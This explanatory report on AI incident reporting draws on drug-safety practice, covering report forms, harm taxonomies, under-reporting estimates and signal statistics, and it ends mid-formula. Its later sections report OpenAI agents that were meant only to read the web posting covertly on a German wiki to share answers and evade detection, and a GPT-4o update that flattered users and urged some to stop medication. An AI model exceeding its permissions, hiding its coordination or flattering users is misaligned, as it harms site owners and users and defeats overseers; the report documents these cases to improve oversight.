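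A useful report identifies the product, the exact model version, the system prompt and any tools connected to the model, such as web search or a customer database. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, normally written by the business that builds the product, that the model receives before the user's first message. Users usually cannot see it. A model that gives careful medical answers in one app may give reckless ones in another because of a single line in the system prompt. If a business considers its prompt a trade secret, it can submit a digital fingerprint instead, which is a short code computed from the text. Reports with the same fingerprint involve the same prompt, so they can be matched without publishing it.

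The report should also preserve access to the transcript, the word-for-word record of what the model did. Investigators need it because models generate text partly at random, so asking the same question again may not reproduce the fault. They also need whatever else influenced the answer, such as uploaded files, web pages the model retrieved and details saved from earlier chats. A company that routinely deletes old conversations has to exempt the relevant ones from deletion as soon as a complaint arrives.

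Transcripts can be very private, and removing names does not always help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data even after names are removed. It would be safer to leave the transcript with the company that already holds it and to put in the report only a conversation number and a fingerprint of the transcript, which would reveal any later alteration.

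The existing forms cover these needs unevenly. As Sidhu and colleagues show, the European Commission's template identifies the product by database number, serial or batch number and software version. The OECD's framework has more on how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several systems were involved. A proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, would add technical documents about the model. Sidhu and colleagues' own template lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, much as E2B does. It has a field for tools but none for the system prompt or the transcript, although under their separate monitoring guidelines, companies should log inputs and outputs. It also appears to require the model's name and version, which few members of the public could supply.

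### Naming the harm

Several public databases already collect reports of AI incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) name the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent. All three take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories instead. Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry and government contribute little.

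The databases also count different things. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that most entries come from the news and can concern any AI system. One of its examples is an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition software despite a ban. The entry documents a misuse of power but not how often the software was wrong. Adding up such entries gives a rough count of news events by type, which cannot describe how any particular model behaves.

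There are at least four well-known taxonomies for sorting incidents. CSET's harm framework and the MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy classify incidents by the harm that occurred, while the repository's causal taxonomy and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy classify them by cause. The AI Incident Database hosts all four, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues think having several taxonomies may be useful because each captures a different aspect of an incident, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction.

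A reporting system needs at least one taxonomy that coders apply to every report. The MIT domain taxonomy would be a poor choice on its own. It has only 24 subdomains, while MedDRA has more than 25,000 preferred terms. Coders could file a wrong dose for a child and a wrong train time under the same subdomain, "false or misleading information". Different coders could also file the wrong dose under "lack of capability or robustness" or "overreliance and unsafe use".

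An AI dictionary could borrow three practices from MedDRA. It should have narrow entry terms in everyday language beneath the broad classes. It should describe what happened and leave the cause to a separate field, because the cause is usually unknown when the report arrives. It should also keep the reporter's words, so that coders can recode old reports when the categories change. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy based on the technology of a few years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

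The designers of a dictionary should have two people code the same reports separately before adopting it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with 179 safety notices from manufacturers, using an international list of device problems. The coders' agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. But the list has 27 top-level categories, and one covers software problems of every kind, so the coders could agree without recording much detail.

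### One incident or many

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. Users posted examples in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. This could count as one incident, because there was one faulty update, or as thousands, because so many people received bad answers. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems.

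Drug safety systems count at more than one level, and AI reporting can do the same. A *report* is one person's account. A *case* is one harmful event, however many people report it. A *fault* is a defect that may cause many cases. If 40 people send 46 reports about a bad update, and 6 of these repeat a case already on file, the database should show 46 reports, 40 cases and one suspected fault. A company could then meet its legal duty with one notice about the fault and a running count of cases. If the system recorded only "one incident", a fault that harmed 40 people would look the same as one that harmed a single person.

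Duplicates are harder to recognise in AI reports than in drug reports. Two drug reports with nearly identical details probably describe the same patient, but two nearly identical complaints about a chatbot may be separate cases, because the same model gives similar answers to similar questions. Software that merges reports on resemblance alone would delete the repeated cases that reveal a fault. Matching reports by conversation number works much better. If the reporter has no conversation number, the receiver can match on the user's account, the product and the time.

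Duplicates are common enough to distort a count badly. Ren and colleagues collected 686 safety notices from the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, and 179 remained after they removed duplicates. Duplicates should be linked rather than discarded, because they can add information. In the American records of aircraft hitting wildlife that Wei and Heim describe, air traffic staff were the source of 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had already come in from elsewhere.

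### A minimum form

No single person can fill in everything an investigator needs. The user knows what happened afterwards, the business knows its system prompt, and the provider knows what it recently changed in the model. The form below therefore passes from one to the next under a single case number. The case, the travel app Rovella and the underlying Model K are invented.

| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
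|---|---|---|
| Case number and linked reports | Receiver | 0417, with a hospital doctor's report of the same case |
| Reporter | User | Mother of the child, willing to answer questions |
| Person harmed | User | Boy aged 6, not a user of the app |
| What happened, in the reporter's words | User | "I asked about malaria tablets for the family. It said one adult tablet a day each." |
| Outcome | User | Repeated vomiting, one night in hospital |
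| Dates, each marked known, estimated or unknown | User | Conversation 3 September (known), harm 5 September (known) |
| Product | User | Rovella for Android |
| Model and version | Business | Model K, version of 20 August |
| System prompt | Business | Prompt 31, in use since 28 August, fingerprint attached |
| Tools and sources | Business | Web search, which retrieved a page on adult doses |
| Transcript | Business or provider | On hold under its conversation number, released with the mother's consent |
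| Recent changes to the model or its safeguards | Provider | None since 20 August |
| Event code | Receiver | Wrong medicine dose, child |
| Seriousness | Receiver | Serious, because of the hospital stay |
| Suspected fault and number of cases | Receiver | Fault 88, seven cases, all with prompt 31 |
| Amount of use | Business | 41,000 conversations about medicines in September |

The mother has to complete only six fields, and she doesn't need to know that Model K exists. Suppose prompt 31 told the assistant to keep its answers short and not to ask follow-up questions. That would explain why it never asked how old the family members were, and an investigator would have reason to check Rovella's instructions first. If the form had given only the model's name, the investigator would probably have started with the provider.

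Some harms develop over several conversations. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a chatbot has been calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. No single message may look alarming, so the form has to accept a range of dates and several conversation numbers. It also has to accept reports from relatives, who may notice a change in the user before the user does.

### Who should run the channel

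Dai and colleagues propose a scheme they call aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain patterns lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

The authors stress combining reports because an organisation can answer every complaint and still learn little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. The authors know of no case where patterns in those complaints led to enforcement or new law, although academics have found troubling trends in the same data. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for patterns across cases and do not resolve individual ones. Many AI companies' help desks probably resemble the bureau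 more than VAERS.

The administrator can be the provider, a business customer or an outside body, and each has a different view of the system.

| Who runs the channel | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model versions, updates, safeguards and its own logs | Repair or withdraw the model | Can ignore findings or keep them quiet, and seldom learns what happened to the user later |
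| Business customer | Its system prompt and tools, users' corrections, often the outcome | Change its instructions, warn its users, press the provider | Cannot see the same fault at other businesses |
| Outside body | Only what reporters send, but across many companies | Publish, compare companies, apply legal pressure | Cannot check logs or repair anything, and may run out of money |

A hospital system in California has tried the second arrangement in the table, a channel run by a business customer. Its doctors could use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, and could comment on any draft in the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. The researchers excluded 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software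 to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medicines, including wrong names, wrong doses and missing instructions for changing a dose gradually.

These comments show that the errors occur, but the proportions mean little. Only 55 of the 470 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seems to reflect a single sleep specialist. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Any AI reporting system should therefore count different reporters as well as reports, which requires a stable code for each reporter even if the name stays hidden.

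Automatic grouping could not replace a dictionary either. On the first run, the software put 148 of the 467 comments into a leftover category, although these clearly included reports of safety problems. The groups became clearer after the researchers removed the unrelated comments and ran the software again.

Feedback on another scribe, Hyperscribe, seems to have gone directly to people who could change the product. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), doctors sent about 107 comments in three months, and the team linked each one to an internal investigation. Some comments led to changes in the code or the prompt, while others showed that the doctor had expected something the software was never meant to do. In a more worrying example, data from different patients was mixed with no clear cause. A hospital could hardly have investigated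 that alone. Other hospitals would want to know about it, but they have no way to find out through a channel inside the company.

Outside bodies have the opposite problem. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports from people who regretted watching videos that YouTube had recommended. It found that non-English speakers fared worst. Dai and colleagues note that YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations. They add that such projects often depend on grants and end when the money runs out.

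Social media cannot replace a proper reporting channel. The GPT-4o update was easy to mock, and examples of it spread quickly, but an undramatic fault that affects only a few people will not spread that way. Providers cannot rely on their own alarms either. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

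The best arrangement is probably a shared form that people can open from several places. Users would report inside the product, where the form can fill in the conversation number automatically, and a copy would go to a body outside the provider's control. For this to work, someone has to trace the product back to the model it uses. Sidhu and colleagues looked at the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found explicit arrangements for such tracing in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's.

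### The evidence from AI medical devices

The closest precedent is the FDA's experience with AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that reads scans. Reports about them go to MAUDE, the FDA's device database, which grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again.

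Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this cannot be right, because the four largest product categories in its table account for only 82%.

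The two manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, so, as with drug reports, the concentration does not show that their products are dangerous. A small number of reports does not show that a product is safe either. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

Much of the basic information was missing. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date (compared with 22% for devices in general), and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). The coded fields could also mislead. Both reports in the "death" category concerned users of the glucose monitor whose deaths, according to the reports' text, were unrelated to it. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease and the company filed the event as an injury, then found that a human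 analyst had made the mistake. A form that recorded the outcome separately from the suspected source of the error would have prevented some of this confusion.

Later work suggests that most AI medical devices have no reports. Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found MAUDE reports for 52 of them, or 5.8%. An analysis of an overlapping group, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, put the share at 5.2%. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. Some recalls may have followed a company's own tests, and the researchers may have missed reports filed under a different product name. Even so, a database with no reports on half of the recalled devices is a weak basis for judging the rest.

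Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* goes further and counts 244 stand-alone AI products with no reports. That is slightly too strong, since Babic and colleagues list two reports in one of the categories Hardian Health describes as empty. Such discrepancies are hard to avoid because regulators' naming systems for devices have no codes for AI. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) had to start from products they already knew, look up their category codes and screen similar devices by hand, because the language-processing software they tried was not accurate enough. A box for "contains AI" would have saved much of this work, and a model identifier would do the same for general-purpose AI.

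The hardest failures to report were those that can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine software that estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it allowed a 20% chance of that. But if the software makes the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. MAUDE has no place to record such an error because every report describes one event.

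The form had no field for several other failures. A device may get worse because its patients now differ from those in its training data, or because the link between symptoms and disease has changed. It may give very different results for two nearly identical patients, or work less well for one ethnic group. Doctors may misread a correct output because it appears in an unfamiliar unit, or find a tool so unhelpful that they ignore it and nobody files a report. General-purpose models can fail in all these ways. For example, if a recruitment assistant ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, no applicant will see anything to report.

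The FDA planned to move MAUDE into its new combined platform by the end of May 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the platform's launch did not change what companies must submit, so the move alone will not fill these gaps. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file an update every three months if they substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use, along with checks for unstable results. AI providers could do this more easily than most device makers because they can run the same test questions on every new version and compare the answers across groups of users.

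## Estimating how much harm goes unreported

A product with few reports may be safe, or its harms may be under-reported. Finding out which requires a count of harms that doesn't rely on those reports. Drug safety researchers have made such counts for decades, and they usually find that the official database holds a small fraction of the cases. Their methods can work for AI too, but the easiest way of applying them would make AI reporting look far more complete than it is.

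### Counting the missing cases

Researchers usually estimate under-reporting by searching thoroughly for drug reactions in a limited group of patients, for instance by reading every record on a hospital ward, and then checking how many of those reactions anyone reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

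The estimated number of cases varies widely across that range. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 5.6 cases, but if 98% do, it stands for 50. A hundred reports could therefore mean 560 cases or 5,000, and half of the studies found rates outside 82% to 98%.

Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often than mild ones, but not consistently. In some of the general practice studies, 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In most of the hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions still went unreported. Nineteen studies each looked for one serious reaction to one drug, and their median under-reporting rate was 85%.

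Even drug reactions that doctors are unlikely to forget can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin comes away in sheets and many patients die. In a Canadian study cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. The 674 came from hospital data and is partly an estimate, because the diagnostic code of the time also covered milder skin diseases and drugs do not cause every case. But if only half of those episodes were drug reactions, and all the reports concerned that half, the reporting rate would still have been 8%.

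The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs and 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. So doctors reported similar reactions 4% of the time in one study and 72% in another. The Australian figure comes from a single centre, which may have had specialists interested in such cases, and a hospital that studies its own reporting is unlikely to be typical.

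Other researchers start from prescriptions. In England, one group used dispensing records to find every patient who had received certain new drugs, then asked each patient's doctor what had happened to the patient since and which events the doctor had reported. This method includes patients who never went to hospital, but it still depends on the doctor having recorded the event.

Researchers can also estimate underreporting by comparing rates, without matching individual patients. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines. It compared the number of spontaneously reported reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number per 10,000 doses used by patients whom researchers actively followed. The method needs a reliable figure for exposure, which AI incident databases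 do not have.

Estimates of under-reporting depend on how researchers look for harm. Questioning every patient will turn up mild nausea that nobody would think of reporting, so it will produce a higher estimate than counting hospital admissions, which will miss those cases.

Reporting habits also change over time. In Ghana, reports per million people rose from 13 in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). If the true rate of harm stayed about the same, applying the 2012 correction factor to the 2018 reports would have overestimated the harm nearly tenfold. For these reasons, multiplying a count of reports by 17 because "94% go unreported" is bad practice. A correction factor is worth using only if someone measured it recently for a similar harm, product and setting.

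### Why people do not report

In the 1970s Bill Inman, the doctor who ran Britain's Yellow Card scheme in its early years, listed the reasons doctors don't report suspected side effects, and drug safety specialists still use his list. Some doctors believe that regulators approve only safe drugs (complacency), feel guilty about having harmed a patient, or fear a lawsuit. Others want to collect cases and publish them first (ambition), don't know what they should report (ignorance), worry about looking foolish over a suspicion (diffidence), or never get round to it (lethargy).

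*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies published between 2007 and 2021. Ignorance, especially the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up as a reason for underreporting in 86% of the studies, and lethargy in 85%. Complacency and diffidence each appeared in a little under half. These percentages depend partly on how often researchers asked about each reason, and they don't measure how many reports go unfiled because of it.

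*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* suggests that reactions also go unreported because health professionals don't suspect them. Of the 132 Finnish professionals surveyed, 55 had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those 55 said they would have done so if they had ever suspected one. People flatter themselves in surveys, but this answer is believable. Shortening the report form would not help when a doctor puts a patient's dizziness down to age and never considers the tablets.

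Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues found in *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* that many patients do not know a reporting scheme exists or think that reporting is the doctor's job. Awkward forms and getting no reply also discourage patients from reporting. Those who do report often want to spare others the same experience, and some report because their doctor would not.

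### What makes reporting rise

Training helps doctors report more. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues published a trial in 2006 that covered about 6,500 doctors in northern Portugal. They randomly chose some districts for short educational sessions aimed at attitudes like the ones on Inman's list. Doctors in those districts then sent about ten times as many reports as doctors in the other districts. The true effect could plausibly have been between 4 and 27 times, and it faded over the following year. In a later Portuguese trial, workshops roughly quadrupled reporting over 20 months, while telephone calls with a similar message made almost no difference.

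Software can do more, because it helps doctors notice reactions they would otherwise miss. Baker, Kaelber and colleagues (2015) tested a program that scanned patients' electronic records for possible reactions in the weeks after a vaccination. When it found one, it prompted the doctor to decide whether to send a report, with most of the form already filled in. The odds of a report were about 30 times higher than before. That figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10 to 95, and it comes from comparing two periods without a randomised control group. Still, an AI provider could copy the idea cheaply. If a user writes "that dose made my son sick", the product could offer to send a report with the conversation number attached.

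Such increases are welcome, but anyone who looks only at the totals will think the product has suddenly become more dangerous. Other things have the same effect without anybody intending it.

How often people report harm may depend on how new a product is. In the 1980s Weber noticed that reports about several anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on the market and then fell, even though doctors kept prescribing them. A later check of 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010 found that most did not follow this pattern. If AI users do report more about new products, reporting may never settle down, because providers replace their models so often.

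Publicity can increase reports of harm far more than harm itself has increased, which drug safety specialists call stimulated reporting. In 2007 New Zealand's supplier of a common thyroid tablet changed the inactive ingredients. According to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie in the *BMJ*, the authorities had received 14 reports about the tablet in 30 years. After newspapers and television covered the change, more than 1,400 arrived in 18 months. Some patients may well have needed a different dose of the new tablet, but the change is unlikely to have made the drug over a hundred times more harmful. It is more likely that the coverage told people what to look for and where to report it.

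Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis examined 2,214 reports in the FDA's database that linked the acne medicine isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers had sent 88% of them, compared with about 4% of reports for drugs in general.

Stimulated reports can be true, so it would be wrong to discard them. A receiver can limit the confusion they cause by asking when the harm happened, when the reporter first suspected the product and what prompted the report. Analysts can then plot cases by the date of the harm and see whether a rise began before the headlines. Swings in reporting also bias the statistics that analysts use to look for signals.

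### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease appear on no list.

Suppose that an AI provider's complaints channel lists 60 people who took a wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. Poison control centres list 50, and 6 people appear on both lists. The provider's channel thus caught 6 of the 50 cases that the poison centres know about, or 12%. If it caught the same share of all cases, then its 60 must be 12% of the total:

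total ≈ 60 × 50 / 6 = 500

The provider's channel therefore missed 440 people, or 88%. The two lists together name 104 different people, which leaves 396 whom neither list contains.

With only six matches, chance alone means the true total could plausibly lie anywhere between about 250 and 1,300. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the analyst spots only three of the six, because the other reports gave different dates or misspelt names, the estimate doubles to 1,000.

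The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a person on one is no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. News coverage breaks this assumption. Suppose there are 500 cases and the press reports on 50 of them. Reporters' calls and worried relatives bring most of those 50 to both lists, while the other 450 rarely appear on either.

| | 50 cases in the news | 450 other cases | Total |
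|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's list | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On the poison centres' list | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Each list is as long as before, but the estimate is now 60 × 50 / 32, or about 94. An analyst would conclude that the provider's channel catches 64% of cases, when it actually catches 12%. The larger overlap also makes the wrong answer look more precise. If people who complain to the provider instead feel they have done their duty and tell nobody else, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

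Analysing the two groups separately helps a little. For the cases in the news, the method gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is correct. For the others, the lists do not overlap, so the method gives no estimate rather than a misleading one. A third list would help more, provided it does not also depend on the news.

Public AI incident databases take most of their entries from the news. Anyone who compared two of them would therefore be estimating how many incidents make the news, and might mistake that for the total number of incidents.

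Matching entries would also be hard. The OECD's monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated, has at least three entries on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in May 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the takeover in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) treats it together with the attack on Hugging Face. A program that matched entries by date would count this takeover as several incidents.

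Providers can get a better estimate by sampling their own records, as drug researchers sample hospital wards. Reviewers could read randomly selected conversations about medicines until they had found 50 in which the AI gave a dangerous dose, then check how many of those 50 users had complained. If two had, the reporting rate would be about 4%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 14%. Because logs don't show whether anyone followed the advice, this method measures how often users report faults. The reporting rate for injuries may differ.

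The same approach would have made the Californian hospital study of AI scribes much more informative. Doctors in that study commented on 0.93% of appointments, but unless a second clinician checks a random sample of notes, nobody can tell whether those comments covered most of the errors or very few.

### Where AI harms drop out

For a report of AI harm to reach an authority, someone has to notice the harm, suspect that an AI system was involved, know where to report it, and take the trouble to do so, and whoever receives the report has to pass it on. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these five steps, about 3% would reach the authority, even though no single step would look especially bad.

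The first two steps are probably harder than they are for medicines, since the person harmed may not know that a model was involved. Some users do not see the harm as harm. For example, a man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him may give the answer a thumbs-up. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the provider and the business using the model may both be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, so finding them depends entirely on reports from those affected. Those people are often the least able to tell that anything has happened. Someone who deliberately uses a model to do harm will never report it.

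Automatic monitoring does not fill the gap left by missing reports. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that, at Microsoft, people had to catch 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and their incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control, partly because reports from people often went to the wrong team first.

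These were mostly technical faults such as slow responses and failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model, the kind of fault most likely to hurt somebody. Software can easily measure slowness but not bad advice, so monitors may well miss more than 38% of harmful outputs. The figures also exclude incidents that neither people nor software detected.

The German wiki case shows that many people can see an incident without anyone outside learning what it is. The primary account is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues. The site, DseWiki, was 25 years old and had received 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents were working on a timed task that required them to look things up on the web. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. On 24 May they found a way to post on the wiki and began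 using it to share answers.

According to Business Today (2026), the wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. At the peak, he removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The moderator had no obvious reason to suspect a laboratory's internal tests and no obvious place to report them.

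Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company had found out and intervened. The public learned of the incident on 4 September, more than three months after the first post, because researchers had searched for rogue agents in late August.

In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, according to two people familiar with the matter. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company later argued in a statement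 that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. That is a fair point about the rules, but a company does not need a standard to tell a website's owner what has been filling up the site.

The European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's incident report on the wiki, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report came through the formal channel before or after the researchers published. Regulators could settle such questions by publishing the date they received each report, even if they keep the contents confidential.

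Fear of liability probably discourages AI companies from reporting more than it did Inman's doctors, since the company that detects a fault would usually also have to pay for it. At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for damage done by their agents. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it also gives them a reason not to disclose it, unless hiding an incident would cost them more.

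Within hours of the wiki story breaking, volunteers began finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI soon counted 18 that nobody had previously disclosed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation found unpublished edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Nobody had publicly connected the outage with rogue agents at the time.

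This stimulated reporting was useful, but a chart by date of report would make the agents' activity appear to peak in September and October, even though most of it took place between May and July. People also looked for OpenAI's agents in particular because they had read about them, so the long list of cases is weak evidence that other companies' agents behaved better.

### Why people report bird strikes

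By one estimate, people report 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States, although reporting is largely voluntary. A voluntary system can therefore capture nearly all cases under the right conditions.

A bird strike leaves a dent, a smear or a carcass on the runway, so the cause is obvious. Pilots, mechanics and airport staff all inspect aircraft or runways as part of their jobs, which gives each of them a separate chance to find the evidence. They seldom have to fear blame, since a strike is rarely the pilot's fault. Reporting is also useful to them. If they can't recognise the bird, they can send feathers to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, which identifies the species for free, and airports use the results to decide which animals to keep away. Reporting is much patchier at small airfields, where fewer people have these duties, which suggests that the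 professional routine matters more than the reporting form.

Most AI harms meet none of these conditions. Bad medical advice leaves no sign that a stranger would recognise, and often only one person sees it. For such harms, the managers of even a well-run channel should probably expect reporting rates closer to those for medicines, and they should measure the rate before treating a low count as reassuring.

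Reporting is more promising for agents that interfere with other people's computers. They leave server logs, and the site's owner has good reason to complain and is seldom at fault. DseWiki's moderator had plenty of evidence and was motivated for weeks, but he had no equivalent of the feather laboratory, where he could send a sample of the strange posts and learn within a few days whose system had written them. The Wikimedia Foundation has asked for something similar: that AI companies make their agents easy for website owners to identify. An authority could run an identification service if providers had to let it check samples against their logs. This would take little work compared with the tens of hours that one moderator spent deleting pages, and each inquiry would also serve as a report.

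## Finding unusual patterns in drug reports

Because regulators seldom know how many cases went unreported or how many people took a medicine, they compare the reports about each medicine with the reports about others. If jaundice makes up 10% of the reports about one medicine but only 1% of the reports about all the others, someone should look into that medicine, however many patients took it. Statisticians have turned this idea into a few short formulas, which regulators run across whole databases to decide which reports their experts should read first.

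### Why reporting rates mislead

Even when regulators know how many patients took a medicine, dividing reports by patients can mislead them. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) shows that reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions rose from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. It is very unlikely that medicines became twice as dangerous in a year. The reporting rate for serious reactions stayed about the same, and most of the rise came from consumers' reports of non-serious reactions, probably because the EU widened its reporting duty in November 2017.

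The number of patients is often a rough estimate too. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) uses national health surveys to estimate how many German children take medicines, because it had no exact figure. The estimate from one survey gave an average of 15.4 reports a year per 100,000 children taking medicines, and the estimate from a later survey gave 21.4.

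The alternative, which Grieve describes in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, is to use all the reports about a drug as the denominator. This needs no outside data, and it cancels some distortions. Suppose doctors report everything about a new drug twice as often as they would for an old one. Instead of 20 jaundice reports out of 200, the database has 40 out of 400, which is still 10%. Reporting jaundice more readily than headaches also makes little difference, as long as doctors do so for every drug. The method becomes less reliable when people become more likely to report one event with one drug.

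### Three measures from one table

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports, of which 200 concern a new migraine medicine. Jaundice appears in 20 of those 200 reports and in 100 of the other 9,800.

| | Jaundice | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine medicine | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other products | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of jaundice among the medicine's reports by its share among all other reports:

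PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (20/200) / (100/9,800) = 9.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds are the number of reports with jaundice divided by the number without it:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (20/180) / (100/9,700) = 10.8

The two ratios are close when the event makes up a small share of the drug's reports, and they differ more as that share grows.

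The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. Jaundice appears in 120 of the 10,000 reports, or 1.2%. If it had no connection with the migraine medicine, about 1.2% of the medicine's 200 reports should mention it:

expected count = 200 × 120 / 10,000 = 2.4

The database has 20, about 8.3 times as many. This figure is lower than the PRR because the medicine's own 20 reports helped to raise the overall share to 1.2%. To get the IC, analysts add a half to both counts and take the logarithm to base 2:

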